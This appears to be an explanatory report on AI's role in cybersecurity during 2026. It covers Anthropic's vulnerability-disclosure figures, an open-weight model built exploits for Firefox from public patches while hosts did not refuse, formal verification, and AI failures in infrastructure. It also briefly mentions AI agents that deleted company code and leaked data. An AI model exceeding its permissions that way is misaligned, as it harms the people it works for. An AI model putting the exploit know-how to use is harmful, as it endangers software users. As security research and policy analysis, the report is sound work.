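| Confirmed as real | 1,726 (90.8% of those checked) | 6,009 (94.2% of those checked) |
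| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 (6.9% of candidates) | 5,087 (13.4% of candidates) |
| Patched | 97 (6.1% of those reported) | 629 (12.4% of those reported) |

Anthropic sends many reports straight to maintainers without an outside check, so the reported flaws include some not counted as confirmed. There were 1,129 of these direct reports in May and 3,225 in November. The share of all candidates that had led to a patch rose from 0.4% to 1.7%.

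The backlog also grew. In June, Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* estimated that Anthropic would need about 2.4 years to report all its candidates at its pace so far. Between the two dates in the table, Anthropic reported about 21 a day. At that rate, reporting the 32,879 candidates that remained in November would take more than four years. Many are probably duplicates or mistakes, so the true backlog is smaller, but someone has to check each candidate to find out.

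### What "fixed" means

VulnCheck sells data on vulnerabilities. In November, its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) put the number of fixed flaws at 217, about a third of the figure on Anthropic's dashboard for the same date.

Both figures come from Anthropic. VulnCheck used the ledger, a public list of individual findings that Anthropic has reported or plans to report. It had 7,349 entries, including 1,654 duplicates and 419 that Anthropic had withdrawn. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) breaks down the other 5,276: 217 (4%) were marked fixed, 4,866 had been reported to maintainers but not marked fixed, and 193 had not yet been reported.

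KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German comparison of the two sets of figures, points out that the dashboard's 629 counts every reported flaw with a patch released by maintainers, whether or not they replied to the report. The ledger reveals a flaw's details only when its disclosure window closes, so the 412 patches missing from VulnCheck's count are probably for flaws that Anthropic has not yet made public.

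The choice of figure matters even more for the trend. On the dashboard, fixing continued between September and November. It showed 421 patches in September, as *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) noted, and 629 by November. That is 208 more in about two months, which is still slow compared with nearly 12,000 new candidates. VulnCheck presented fixing as stalled because it found only 15 new fixes in the ledger over the same period.

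Neither figure shows how many people have installed the patches. A flaw counts as patched once the maintainers release a fix, even if most of the affected machines still run the old version. The dashboard also leaves out flaws that maintainers fixed before Anthropic's report reached them.

The largest omission is the partners' work on their own software. According to Anthropic, the partners had together found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity flaws by May. The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical severity. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had fixed 271 vulnerabilities in a single release, more than the total marked fixed in the ledger six months later. Anthropic has not published how many flaws the partners have fixed in total, so outsiders cannot calculate what share of their findings they have fixed.

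### A record year for vulnerabilities

Glasswing accounts for only a small part of what happened to software security in 2026. By mid-November, researchers and companies had recorded more than 100,000 vulnerabilities, over twice the total for 2025, as the French technology site Clubic reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4%, which implies that they are exploiting about twice as many flaws. Many of the newest flaws have also been public for only a few weeks, so attackers may not have exploited them yet.

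VulnCheck traced 442 of the year's entries in the standard public catalogue of software flaws, known as CVEs, to Anthropic. That is about 0.5% of the total, and attackers had exploited two of the 442. Garrity takes this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. The exploitation figures fit equally well with defenders having reached those flaws first, which was the purpose of the project.

Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October, more than in any earlier full year, and credited language models for the volume, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026). Microsoft is a Glasswing partner, but its total includes flaws found by any method, so it doesn't measure what the project achieved. The total shows how quickly a company can fix flaws when it owns the code and pays the engineers.

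### Undisclosed evidence

For much of the project, outsiders have had to rely on Anthropic's own account of its results, and Anthropic sells the model whose abilities it was describing. A week after the announcement of "thousands" of flaws, VulnCheck could find only one CVE explicitly attributed to Glasswing.

The main argument for this secrecy is sound, because details of an unpatched flaw are most useful to attackers. As a compromise, Anthropic published a *hash* of each report, a short fingerprint that anyone can compute from the full text but that doesn't reveal the text. When Anthropic later publishes a report, readers can check that its fingerprint matches the one posted earlier, which shows that Anthropic already had the report then and that nobody has altered it since. A match doesn't show that the flaw was real or serious, and the partners' ten thousand findings have no public record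 of this kind.

Outsiders have found problems where they have been able to check. In September, Garrity compared the severity ratings that Claude and the maintainers had given the same findings. Claude had put 91.5% of the findings in the top two categories, and the maintainers only 51.3%. On 16 November, Anthropic acknowledged in *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) that it had missed its own deadlines for disclosing some high- and critical-severity flaws, and it gave their maintainers another 30 days.

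Another of Garrity's criticisms rests on a misunderstanding of what the ledger counts as a duplicate. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that turned out to be the same bug as another of Anthropic's own, while flaws that were already known count as withdrawn. Garrity took the rise in duplicates, from 2 to well over 1,600 in two months, as a sign that other people were finding the flaws while Anthropic withheld them. The duplicates do show that Anthropic had reported many bugs to maintainers more than once.

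The 94.2% in the table applies only to findings that outside firms have checked, about a sixth of all candidates. It also includes real bugs that were already known or that maintainers don't intend to fix.

### Whether Mythos Preview was necessary

If models already on sale could find the same flaws, withholding one more would achieve little. There is some evidence that they could. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, found 22 Firefox vulnerabilities in two weeks, 14 of them high-severity. Anthropic accepts that generally available models can find large numbers of flaws. The company AISLE also found and fixed a vulnerability in OpenSSL, another widely used encryption library, well before Anthropic reported it.

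Mythos Preview still seems to have been a large step up. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws while testing it, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6, although it may also have put more work into the later search. The difference was clearer in carrying out attacks, where Mythos Preview was the first model to complete AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a company network. The critics seem right that defenders could have started without Mythos Preview, and many probably should have. Keeping it from attackers made more sense, because far fewer models could turn flaws into working attacks than could find them.

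### The burden on maintainers

The strongest evidence for this complaint comes from curl, a widely used tool for transferring data. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote in May that after hours of checking, only one of five "confirmed" findings from Mythos proved to be a vulnerability, and it was low-severity. By November Stenberg had received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 whose results VulnCheck could see, 19 were not vulnerabilities, six were low-severity and nine were still awaiting assessment. Since late October, curl has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only as public issues, because of the "avalanche" of reports from all sources.

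Anthropic has responded partly by letting projects opt in to scanning. Its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) introduced OSS Scanner, which scans a project's code for free and sends the findings directly to its maintainers. At the time, Anthropic had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities. Anthropic also says it agrees on a sustainable pace with a project before sending it many findings, and includes a patch or another mitigation where possible.

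The scanner avoids Anthropic's shortage of reviewers mainly by moving the reviewing to maintainers. That is reasonable for a well-staffed project that wants every lead, but a volunteer who has to work through 19 false alarms may well have less time for real flaws. KIberblick runs a much smaller AI vulnerability search and checks every finding before reporting it. It had reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and maintainers had fixed 80% of those flaws. These projects may have been easier to work with than Anthropic's 680, but the contrast with Anthropic's 12% suggests that careful checking before a report saves a lot of effort afterwards.

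### How long the head start lasted

Another closed model caught up within about three weeks of the announcement. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that by the end of April, AISI had found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the 32-step attack in 2 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for Mythos Preview. Ten attempts are too few to show a real difference between the models. On AISI's expert-level tasks, which test individual hacking skills, GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% and Mythos Preview 68.6%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

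Anthropic then regained some of its lead with a newer version of the same model. In later AISI tests, this version completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5. It was also the first model to complete a second simulated attack, on an industrial control system.

Releasing a capable closed model doesn't end the buffer if its safeguards hold. According to mythos.one, Anthropic made its first general release of a Mythos-class model, Claude Fable 5, on 9 June. That model passed high-risk requests to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. Attackers who couldn't get past such safeguards still had to wait for an open-weight model with similar capabilities.

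Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, released its weights at about the end of the month, after two weeks of safety evaluation with vetted security partners. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that the model built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. Defenders' head start therefore lasted a little under five months, from the April announcement to the release of those weights. It was somewhat longer for Glasswing partners, many of whom had been using Mythos Preview for several weeks before the announcement.

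Around the time the weights came out, Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 patches for 26,153 candidate flaws, or 1.6%. Most of the real flaws Mythos Preview had found in open-source software were therefore probably still there for GLM-5.3 to find. The partners had probably got much further with their own products. Some patches also matter far more than others, since the single flaw in wolfSSL affected software on billions of devices.

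According to Blanco, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert found no serious attacks publicly attributed to GLM-5.3 by 6 October. This is mildly encouraging, but a month or so is a short time, and victims often can't tell whether an attacker used a model, or which one.

Moonshot tried to limit misuse of its next open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, by removing material about cyberattacks from the training data. This cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The share of the test that the model failed roughly doubled, but it still scored far above its predecessor, which got 33%. The released model still matched Anthropic's June model in AISI's simulated attacks.

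Anthropic now expects flaws to stay private for much less time because different models increasingly find the same bugs. From January 2027, it will give maintainers 30 days instead of 90 to deal with high- and critical-severity flaws, and 45 days for others, with exceptions for software that is hard to update, such as in critical infrastructure. It will also publish full technical details 30 days after a patch becomes available, instead of 45. Thirty days is about twice the average time it took to patch a serious flaw in May, which should be manageable for a project with one report but much harder for one with forty-five. Users will also have less time to install the patch before the details are published, and attackers can work out an exploit from the patch itself.

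## After a fix is written: the Firefox study and machine-checked proofs

A patch protects only the machines that have installed it, and it reveals the flaw that remains on the others. Suppose a program stores a numbered list of five items and returns the one a user asks for. The programmers forgot to check the number, so a user who asks for item 6 gets whatever the computer has stored just after the list, perhaps part of someone's password. The patch is a single line that refuses any number above 5. Anyone who compares the new code with the old can see that asking for item 6 will still work on machines without the patch.

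Real patches are harder to read, and turning a known weakness into a working attack used to take a lot of time and expertise. That gave users some protection during the *patch gap*, the time between when a fix is published and when it reaches their machines. Open-source developers often publish a change to the source code days or weeks before they ship it in a release, which users then have to install.

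The time between a flaw becoming public and someone exploiting it has fallen from months to days, and sometimes to hours, according to *National Cyber Resilience in the Age of AI*, an Estonian plan for national cyber defence (Raieste, Grünberg and colleagues, 2026). In Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026), Hido Cohen of the security firm Dream describes an attacker who built a working exploit nine hours after a critical flaw was disclosed and then aimed it at government customers. Cohen says most organisations would not even have met to approve the patch by then.

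### Six Firefox releases at about $1,000 each

On 29 October 2026, Epoch AI published a study of what an open-weight model can do in the patch gap, summarised in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026). The study used Firefox, whose security fixes Mozilla puts into the public source code before shipping them. Mozilla describes these fixes as ordinary improvements and gives no details of the flaws, as *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* explains (Cornelißen, 2026).

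The researchers gave GLM-5.3 a release of Firefox, a few simple tools and the information that was public on the day the release came out. They told the model to look for fixes that had not yet reached the stable version, then left it to identify which changes were security fixes, choose which flaws to exploit and build the attack on its own. To succeed, it had to produce a web page that, once opened, read a file from the visitor's computer and sent it to the attacker without any further click.

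GLM-5.3 successfully attacked all six Firefox releases that Mozilla shipped between 17 September and 26 October. Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing. The model had up to 48 hours per attempt, and its fastest success took 12 hours. A criminal with the same exploit could have stolen saved passwords and login cookies from Firefox, which has 200 million users.

Six out of six counts releases, so it doesn't give the chance that any single attempt succeeds. The six results are also less independent than they look, because the attacks on the most recent releases all used the same unpublished flaw, each combined with a flaw revealed by a public fix. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains that attackers usually have to combine flaws to get through a browser's layers of protection. Ament and colleagues reported the unpublished flaw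 to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159 on 27 October. That should make later attacks of this kind harder, but we can't tell from the six results how much harder.

The $1,000 figure excludes preparation. Epoch spent more than $100,000 on all the Firefox work, or at least $17,000 per release. Some of that paid for an offline copy of what was public at the time, which an attacker today probably wouldn't need. The cost to a competent criminal is therefore probably between $1,000 and $17,000, and even the higher figure is small given how many people could be victims.

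Epoch spent a similar amount testing GLM-5.3 on Google's Chrome browser, and the model failed to compromise it. Ament and colleagues don't find this very reassuring, because better instructions or a stronger open-weight model might succeed. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that every well-defended program is as exposed as Firefox was. Ament and colleagues make no claim about whether open-weight models help attackers more than defenders overall.

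None of the companies that hosted the model, including Zhipu itself, refused the work. The researchers described the task as a security exercise but otherwise behaved as a real attacker would. The lack of refusals agrees with what Fasano and colleagues found a month earlier when they tested how easily people could get round the model's safeguards.

Closed models could already do this kind of work, and Epoch showed that a model anyone can download could do it too. In June, Anthropic reported in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* that Mythos Preview had built working exploits from 8 of 18 recent Firefox patches. Anthropic counted patches, whereas Epoch counted releases, and an attacker can choose among all the patches in a release. If a model can exploit 8 in 18 patches and a release contains three independent ones, its chance of exploiting at least one is 1 − (10/18)³, or about 83%.

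### Ways to shorten the gap, and their costs

In *a year to fix security*, the blogger jyn argues that frontier models can find and repair flaws in the time left, and that the remaining difficulty is deploying the repairs. There are several ways to speed up deployment, but each has drawbacks.

Developers can release more often. Mozilla recently moved its small updates from a monthly to a roughly weekly schedule, and Chrome also ships updates every week. For the Firefox patches in Anthropic's study, the median wait between publication and release was 19 days, which is fast for the industry. With weekly releases, the wait would average three and a half days if every fix made it into the next release. GLM-5.3 needed between half a day and two days to produce a working exploit, so weekly releases would remove most of the exposure but still leave an attacker about two to three days before the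 average fix shipped. They also leave developers less time to test each release, and customers who do their own testing have to do it more often.

Ament and colleagues also suggest keeping security fixes private until they are ready to ship. An open-source project that does this loses some of the benefit of being open, because outside contributors can't check a change they can't see. Secrecy also helps less if someone else finds the same flaw. The usual 90-day disclosure window rests partly on the assumption that a flaw's finder is probably the only person who knows about it. The security researcher Himanshu Anand says that assumption no longer holds, according to The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*.

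A recent case supports Anand. The security firm Calif used an OpenAI model to find a critical flaw in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites, and another firm, Wiz, found it independently. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes how PHP's maintainers wrote the fixes over two months while Wiz, Cloudflare and others helped prepare protections before the disclosure. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* that OpenAI has since drawn on the experience to write a five-stage plan in which the maintainers decide who learns of a flaw first. Telling more organisations lets more of them prepare but makes a leak more likely.

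Hiding the source code altogether doesn't help much either. Microsoft doesn't publish the code of the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, but Mythos Preview worked from the finished programs and turned 8 of 21 kernel patches into complete attacks. The first demonstration took 31 minutes and the longest exploit about 5.7 hours, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026).

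Once a release is out, automatic updates remove most of the remaining delay. Firefox downloads fixes in the background and needs only a restart to install them, which is one reason Anthropic regards it as close to the best case for defenders. Businesses typically take many weeks or months to install patches, partly because a patch can crash the system it is supposed to protect and many patches require the business to stop work while they install. With automatic updates, nobody tests the patch locally first, and a faulty one can reach every machine at about the same time. A developer can limit the damage by updating a small share of machines first, but the rest stay vulnerable for longer.

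Stopgaps also exist for machines that can't restart immediately. In November, OpenAI and the network company Cisco introduced Shirudo, free software that shields a running Linux system while its operators roll out a patch. In a controlled test, a shield written by OpenAI's coding agent blocked an attempted attack on a running service. The result is encouraging, but it covers only one attack, and the tool's developers reported it themselves.

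Some devices never get a patch because the manufacturer has stopped supporting them or they have to keep running. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists old network equipment and industrial control systems among the fragile parts of cybersecurity that large companies should help to secure. Replacing them is expensive and slow. Until the owner replaces such a device, any flaw found in it stays open, and the owner can only make the flaw harder to reach, for example by disconnecting the device from the internet.

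### OpenAI's "defender's window"

On 21 October 2026, OpenAI published a blueprint for cyber defence. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes the present as a "defender's window", a period when AI can give defenders an advantage that may not last. The window, like Toner's adaptation buffer, ends when advanced hacking ability becomes widely available.

The blueprint recommends that governments require everyone in the AI supply chain to secure the systems they control. This covers developers of frontier models, companies that host models or offer them to the public, and users. Governments should also help modernise cyber defences and strengthen public institutions. Developers should give defenders access to advanced AI and apply the lessons of incidents involving AI agents to their own monitoring, security and emergency response. Governments and developers should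 both deal with decades-old problems such as insecure software, weak access controls, and too little money for maintenance and recovery.

OpenAI's August open letter, *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, is more specific about who needs help. It asks governments to fund essential services that lack the staff or budget to act, and to give hospitals, water utilities and local governments capable defensive AI, authorised testing and hands-on support. It asks AI companies to contribute access to models, significant funding and training. It also calls on every organisation to upgrade or replace weak systems and, where a patch would disrupt an essential service, to add other protections and check that they work. The letter sets no amounts or deadlines.

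OpenAI sells the kind of model it wants defenders to use, so its advice deserves some caution. But it is also asking for binding requirements on itself, and an embarrassing mistake gives it reason to. Brockman, OpenAI's president, admitted in *The Defender's Window* that the company had underestimated its models' real-world hacking ability before they broke into the AI platform Hugging Face.

Epoch's study, published eight days after the blueprint, suggests that the defender's window had closed for turning browser patches into attacks when Zhipu released GLM-5.3's weights. Experts who spoke to Axios in July expected almost the reverse of such a window, with attackers automating their work first and defenders seeing the gains from AI two or three years later. Both descriptions may be right about different defenders. Mozilla has already gained a great deal from AI because it can repair its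 own code and send the result to users within days. A water utility that has to wait for a supplier's patch, and then for a safe moment to install it, has gained much less.

### Proving that a flaw is absent

All of these measures try to get a fix to users sooner. Another approach is to keep the flaw out of the program in the first place, so that there is no fix for an attacker to study. *Formal verification* tries to do this by proving mathematically that a program has a stated property on every possible input, whereas testing covers only the inputs that someone tries.

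Take a program that adds up a list of *L* numbers, where *i* is the position it has reached:

1. Set the total to 0 and *i* to 1.
2. If *i* is greater than *L*, stop.
3. Add item *i* to the total.
4. Increase *i* by 1 and go back to step 2.

The goal is to prove that the program never reads outside the list. It reads only in step 3, so this means proving that 1 ≤ *i* ≤ *L* whenever it gets there. Since *i* starts at 1 and only increases, it is always at least 1. Step 2 stops the program if *i* is greater than *L*, so *i* is at most *L* in step 3. This holds for a list of any length, including an empty one, where the program stops before reading anything.

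If a programmer mistakenly writes "greater than *L* + 1" in step 2, one can prove only that *i* is at most *L* + 1. The proof therefore fails, and the program does read one item too many. A test could easily miss this, because the total still comes out right if the memory just after the list happens to contain a zero.

A proof checker is a program that checks each step of such an argument and rejects the proof if any step doesn't follow. People or other software still have to find the argument, including helpful facts such as "*i* is always at least 1". *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025), by the developers of Dafny, a programming language for verified software, explains that their tools automate much of this work. But programmers often have to supply some of these facts themselves, which takes knowledge of logic that most of them lack.

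The proof also covers only the property someone wrote down. If the program starts with *i* at 2, it skips the first number and usually gives the wrong total, but it never reads outside the list, so the proof still succeeds. Ruling out this mistake requires proving a stronger property, that whenever the program reaches step 2, the total equals the sum of items 1 to *i* − 1. This is true at the start because there is nothing to add up, and each round keeps it true by adding item *i* before moving to the next item. When the program stops, *i* is *L* + 1, so the total is the sum of the whole list.

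### From 20 person-years to 123 libraries

Proofs about real software have been extremely laborious. The best-known example is seL4, a small operating system kernel. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, reports that proving its 8,700 lines of code correct took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. That is 23 lines of proof and roughly half a working day per line of code. CompCert, a verified compiler (a program that translates source code into instructions for a chip), needed eight lines of proof per line of code. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) lists CompCert among the first major successes of large-scale verification.

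Kleppmann expects AI to make proofs far cheaper, and the argument is strong. A person usually has to spend time finding a language model's mistakes, but with proofs the checker finds them and the model tries again. The checker is a small, verified program, so a false proof is very unlikely to get through. In *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, Galois, a company that specialises in such methods, reported that an earlier version of Anthropic's coding agent could complete many complex proof steps alone but still needed an expert to manage the project.

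In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, published on 22 October 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic ran the project with a partner, Theorem. In some cases Claude first had to patch bugs it had found, because a program can't be proved free of a flaw it still has.

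It would be a mistake to set 123 libraries against one kernel and calculate a speed-up. The seL4 team proved that the kernel does what its specification says, which corresponds to proving that the total is right. The new proofs cover particular security properties, which is closer to proving that the program stays inside the list. One of the results concerns a library for RISC-V, an open design for computer chips. It shows that single-threaded test programs built from the library can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. Each part of that statement marks a limit:

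- Larger inputs could still cause a memory error. Suppose the adding program stores *i* in a counter that goes back to 0 after 255, as very small counters do. It works on every list of up to 254 items and then reads outside any longer one. A proof for lists of up to 200 items would be correct and would not reveal the problem.
- Programs that do several things at once are outside the proof. One thread (a sequence of steps that runs alongside others) might shorten a list while another is reading it.
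- The proof is about the test programs. A different program could call the library in a way that none of them does.
- Flaws that don't involve memory errors remain possible. A program can handle memory perfectly and still accept a forged certificate.

A proof about source code doesn't rule out errors caused by a faulty compiler or chip, though a verified compiler like CompCert helps with the compiler errors. Developers also have to update the proof when they change the program, or it no longer applies to the version people use.

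Even with these limits, ruling out memory errors would be valuable. In one of Epoch's attempts, GLM-5.3 started from a public fix for a memory bug in Firefox. If a proof had covered that code, there would have been no such bug to fix. Proofs also favour defenders more than bug-hunting does, because a finished proof is of little use to an attacker. However, an attacker can still try to verify someone else's open-source code and look for bugs where the proof fails.

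A verified library doesn't protect devices that still run an older version. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* therefore recommends starting with widely used codebases of under 200,000 lines and making concrete plans to get people to adopt the verified code. It also calls for other measures that work on larger codebases and deliver results sooner.

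## Keeping critical infrastructure running when AI fails

Automatic updates spread mistakes as quickly as they spread security fixes. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike accidentally caused an outage when it sent a faulty update to computers running Falcon, its software for detecting attacks. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that 8.5 million Windows machines were affected. That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but airlines, banks, hospitals, broadcasters and emergency services depended on many of them.

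According to CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary* (2024), the software expected 20 input fields and the update contained 21. The mismatch made the program read memory outside its list of inputs, which crashed the computer. Four earlier updates of the same kind had worked.

CrowdStrike could not repair the machines over the internet. Someone had to go to each one and start it in a restricted mode with no network connection. The news site Dark Reading reported that this took about 15 minutes on average. If the owner had encrypted the disk, which is good security practice, that person also had to find the key. At that rate, repairing 8.5 million machines would take one person more than a thousand years of full-time work. Thousands of organisations shared the job, and ten days later about 99% of the usual number of machines were back online.

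*Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect on US hospitals by checking from outside whether their internet services responded. Of 2,232 hospitals with usable data, 759 (34%) had disruptions just after the CrowdStrike update. Of the 1,098 services that went down, 239 were used directly in patient care, including health records, scans and fetal monitoring. Most hospital services recovered within six hours, but about 8% were down for more than two days. Some services that did not respond to outside checks may still have worked inside the hospital, and the study did not measure whether patients came to harm.

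Recovery times varied widely even between similar companies. On the Monday after the outage, United, JetBlue and American together cancelled fewer than 200 flights, while Delta cancelled 1,160 (Fortune, 2024). Delta had to restart its systems one by one and then wait for them to synchronise. Its chief executive said in a television interview that the outage cost the airline $500 million (Fortune, 2024). The insurance firm Parametrix (2024) had estimated an average direct loss of $143 million per large US airline, and a total of $5.4 billion for the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft. It expected insurance to cover no more than 10% to 20% of that total.

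CrowdStrike has since added checks on the number of fields and now releases such updates in stages. If the July update had gone to 1% of the affected machines first, it would have crashed 85,000 of them instead of 8.5 million.

An ordinary programming mistake caused the outage, not AI, although Falcon uses machine learning to spot attacks. The outage is good evidence of what can happen when one widely used product fails and of how slow repair by hand can be, but we can't infer from it how often AI systems will fail. Their failures may also look quite different. A crashed computer is obvious, whereas a model that forecasts electricity demand badly may keep producing plausible numbers for hours. But if the model runs on its supplier's servers, the supplier may be able to restore the previous version in minutes without visiting anyone.

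### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will have serious accidents however many safety devices their designers add. He blamed a combination of two properties. *Interactive complexity* means that failures in different parts of a system can combine in ways that its designers did not foresee and its operators struggle to understand. *Tight coupling* means that there is little spare time or capacity to notice an error and respond. Perrow called the resulting accidents "normal" because they follow from how the system fits together, though they may be rare. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), a paper for the research organisation RAND, applies his argument to AI.

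Imagine a water utility that uses AI to run its pumps when electricity is cheap. One night the reservoir's level sensor gets stuck on "full", so the AI system leaves the pumps off. The low-water alarm relies on the same sensor and doesn't go off. A maintenance crew also happens to have closed the pipe from the neighbouring reservoir. The utility could have coped with either problem alone, but together they let the reservoir empty. If it holds two days' supply, somebody will probably notice in time, but with only two hours' supply the taps may run dry before anyone understands why. A second sensor would prevent this accident, but it would add another part that could mislead the operators.

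Jackson expects AI to make such accidents more likely. Companies and governments are putting AI agents into systems that are already complex, and the agents can behave unpredictably and act very fast. Jackson concludes that we should assume a future of "normal AI accidents". This seems sensible for planning, but Perrow's theory gives no accident rate, and it is hard to test because a system with no accidents so far may still have one later. AI can also loosen the coupling, for example when a model spots a failing transformer a week early and the operator has time to replace it.

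Most of the accidents Jackson considers would fall far short of a catastrophe, but together they could consume much of what a country gains from AI. Jackson therefore argues that a country that manages accidents well could overtake one that adopted advanced AI earlier. How long that takes depends on how much less it loses to accidents. For example, two countries might each gain $100 billion a year from AI, with the one that started two years earlier losing $40 billion a year to accidents. The late starter would need twelve years to catch up in total net gains if it lost $30 billion a year, but only four if it lost $10 billion.

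### Five utilities and one model

When several utilities depend on the same AI model, one failure can disrupt all of them at once. Suppose five utilities each need an AI model to deliver their service, and each model fails on 1% of days. If the five models fail independently, the chance that all of them fail on the same day is 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion, which is about once in 27 million years. If all five utilities use the same model, they all fail together on 1% of days, or three to four times a year.

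| Arrangement | At least one utility fails | All five fail |
|---|---|---|
| Five independent models | 4.9% of days | 1 day in 10 billion |
| Three utilities share one model, two share another | 2.0% of days | 1 day in 10,000 |
| All five share one model | 1% of days | 1 day in 100 |
| All five share one model, but each can switch to manual operation nine times in ten | 0.4% of days | 1 day in 10 million |

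The first three arrangements average the same number of failures, one utility-day in every 20 days. Sharing a model makes days with any failure rarer, but a region can cope with one failed utility much better than with five. In the United States, crews and supplies from unaffected areas normally move into the affected one. *The Gathering AI Storm and Challenge to Stability* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) points out that simultaneous crises would stretch that help thin.

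Real suppliers fall somewhere between the first row and the third. Two models from different companies may run in the same data centre, or may have been trained on much the same data and make the same mistakes. The last row also assumes that the utilities' attempts at manual operation succeed or fail independently, which won't be true if, say, all five have let their trained operators go.

### AI already at work in infrastructure

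*Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), a study published by the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, describes AI as becoming essential to managing the US energy grid, keeping transport safe and protecting communications networks. AI also depends on infrastructure, because its data centres need power, water and telecommunications. A few companies own much of the computing involved. The advocacy group ARI (2026) wants the US government to treat AI infrastructure as a critical sector in its own right, partly because existing rules don't manage risks that affect the whole sector.

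How much an AI failure matters depends on what the system does. Power companies use AI to balance supply and demand on the grid and to detect odd behaviour, and transport operators use it to coordinate traffic, according to HSToday's *AI in Critical Infrastructure*. OpenMined, a non-profit, also lists analytics dashboards for industrial control systems and, more recently, groups of AI agents that help staff make decisions. A bad forecast may only cost a power company money, because staff can correct the plan during the day, whereas a bad command to a pump or switch takes effect at once.

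The AI accidents that Jackson lists are mostly on a smaller scale. Agents have deleted companies' code, leaked sensitive information and disrupted commercial platforms, but the list includes no power cuts or loss of water supply. Such cases can't be ruled out, because the list is only a set of examples and operators may not know, or may not disclose, that AI contributed to a failure. Walton (2026) reports in *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’* that regulators in New York are auditing how utilities use AI because of the risk in a "growing dependency".

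Pendleton and colleagues want safeguards in place now, before AI is built so deeply into infrastructure that reversing course becomes too expensive. They compare the present with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet. Utilities have struggled with cyber threats ever since. Most available safeguards reduce the efficiency that made AI attractive.

### Running by hand

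Manual operation shortens an outage, or prevents it if staff can take over quickly enough. In 2021 a ransomware attack led to the shutdown of Colonial Pipeline, the largest US pipeline for refined oil products. The essay in Small Wars Journal suggests that the company may not have planned adequately for shutting down and restarting by hand. Such a plan would also help after an accident, as would much of the operational resilience that the OT Cyber Coalition, an industry group, wants at the centre of US policy on AI security.

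The essay recommends borrowing PACE (primary, alternate, contingency, emergency), a rule the US military uses for communications. At a waterworks, the primary system might be the AI controller, and the alternate might be a conventional program with fixed rules. The contingency could be an operator setting the pumps from the control room. The emergency plan could be a crew turning valves on site, which is the only one of the four that would work if every computer were down.

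The main cost of being able to run without AI is staff. Price (2026), in *Preparedness for the AI Era Requires a Reserve of Critical Workers*, warns that training and career pipelines could collapse if employers assume that permanent automation is near, leaving too few people able to do essential work. Suppose a waterworks needs twelve operators to run by hand and three to run with AI. Keeping the other nine on the payroll would cancel the savings in wages. Five such utilities could share a reserve of nine if only one failed at a time, but if all five depend on the same model, they may lose it together and need 45 extra operators at once.

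### Using more than one supplier

Spreading utilities across AI suppliers limits how many fail together. In the table, moving from one shared model to two makes a total failure a hundred times rarer, but it also doubles the number of days on which some utility fails. The region must also pay for two sets of contracts, integration work and safety tests, and some utilities may end up with the weaker product.

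An individual utility has little reason to bear these costs. It fails on 1% of days whichever model it picks, and the benefit of picking a different model from its neighbours goes to the region as a whole. A regulator may therefore have to require some diversity. A utility benefits directly from keeping a second model on standby, but it then pays for both, and the standby is useless if both models run in the same data centre and that data centre fails.

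### Limits on what AI may control

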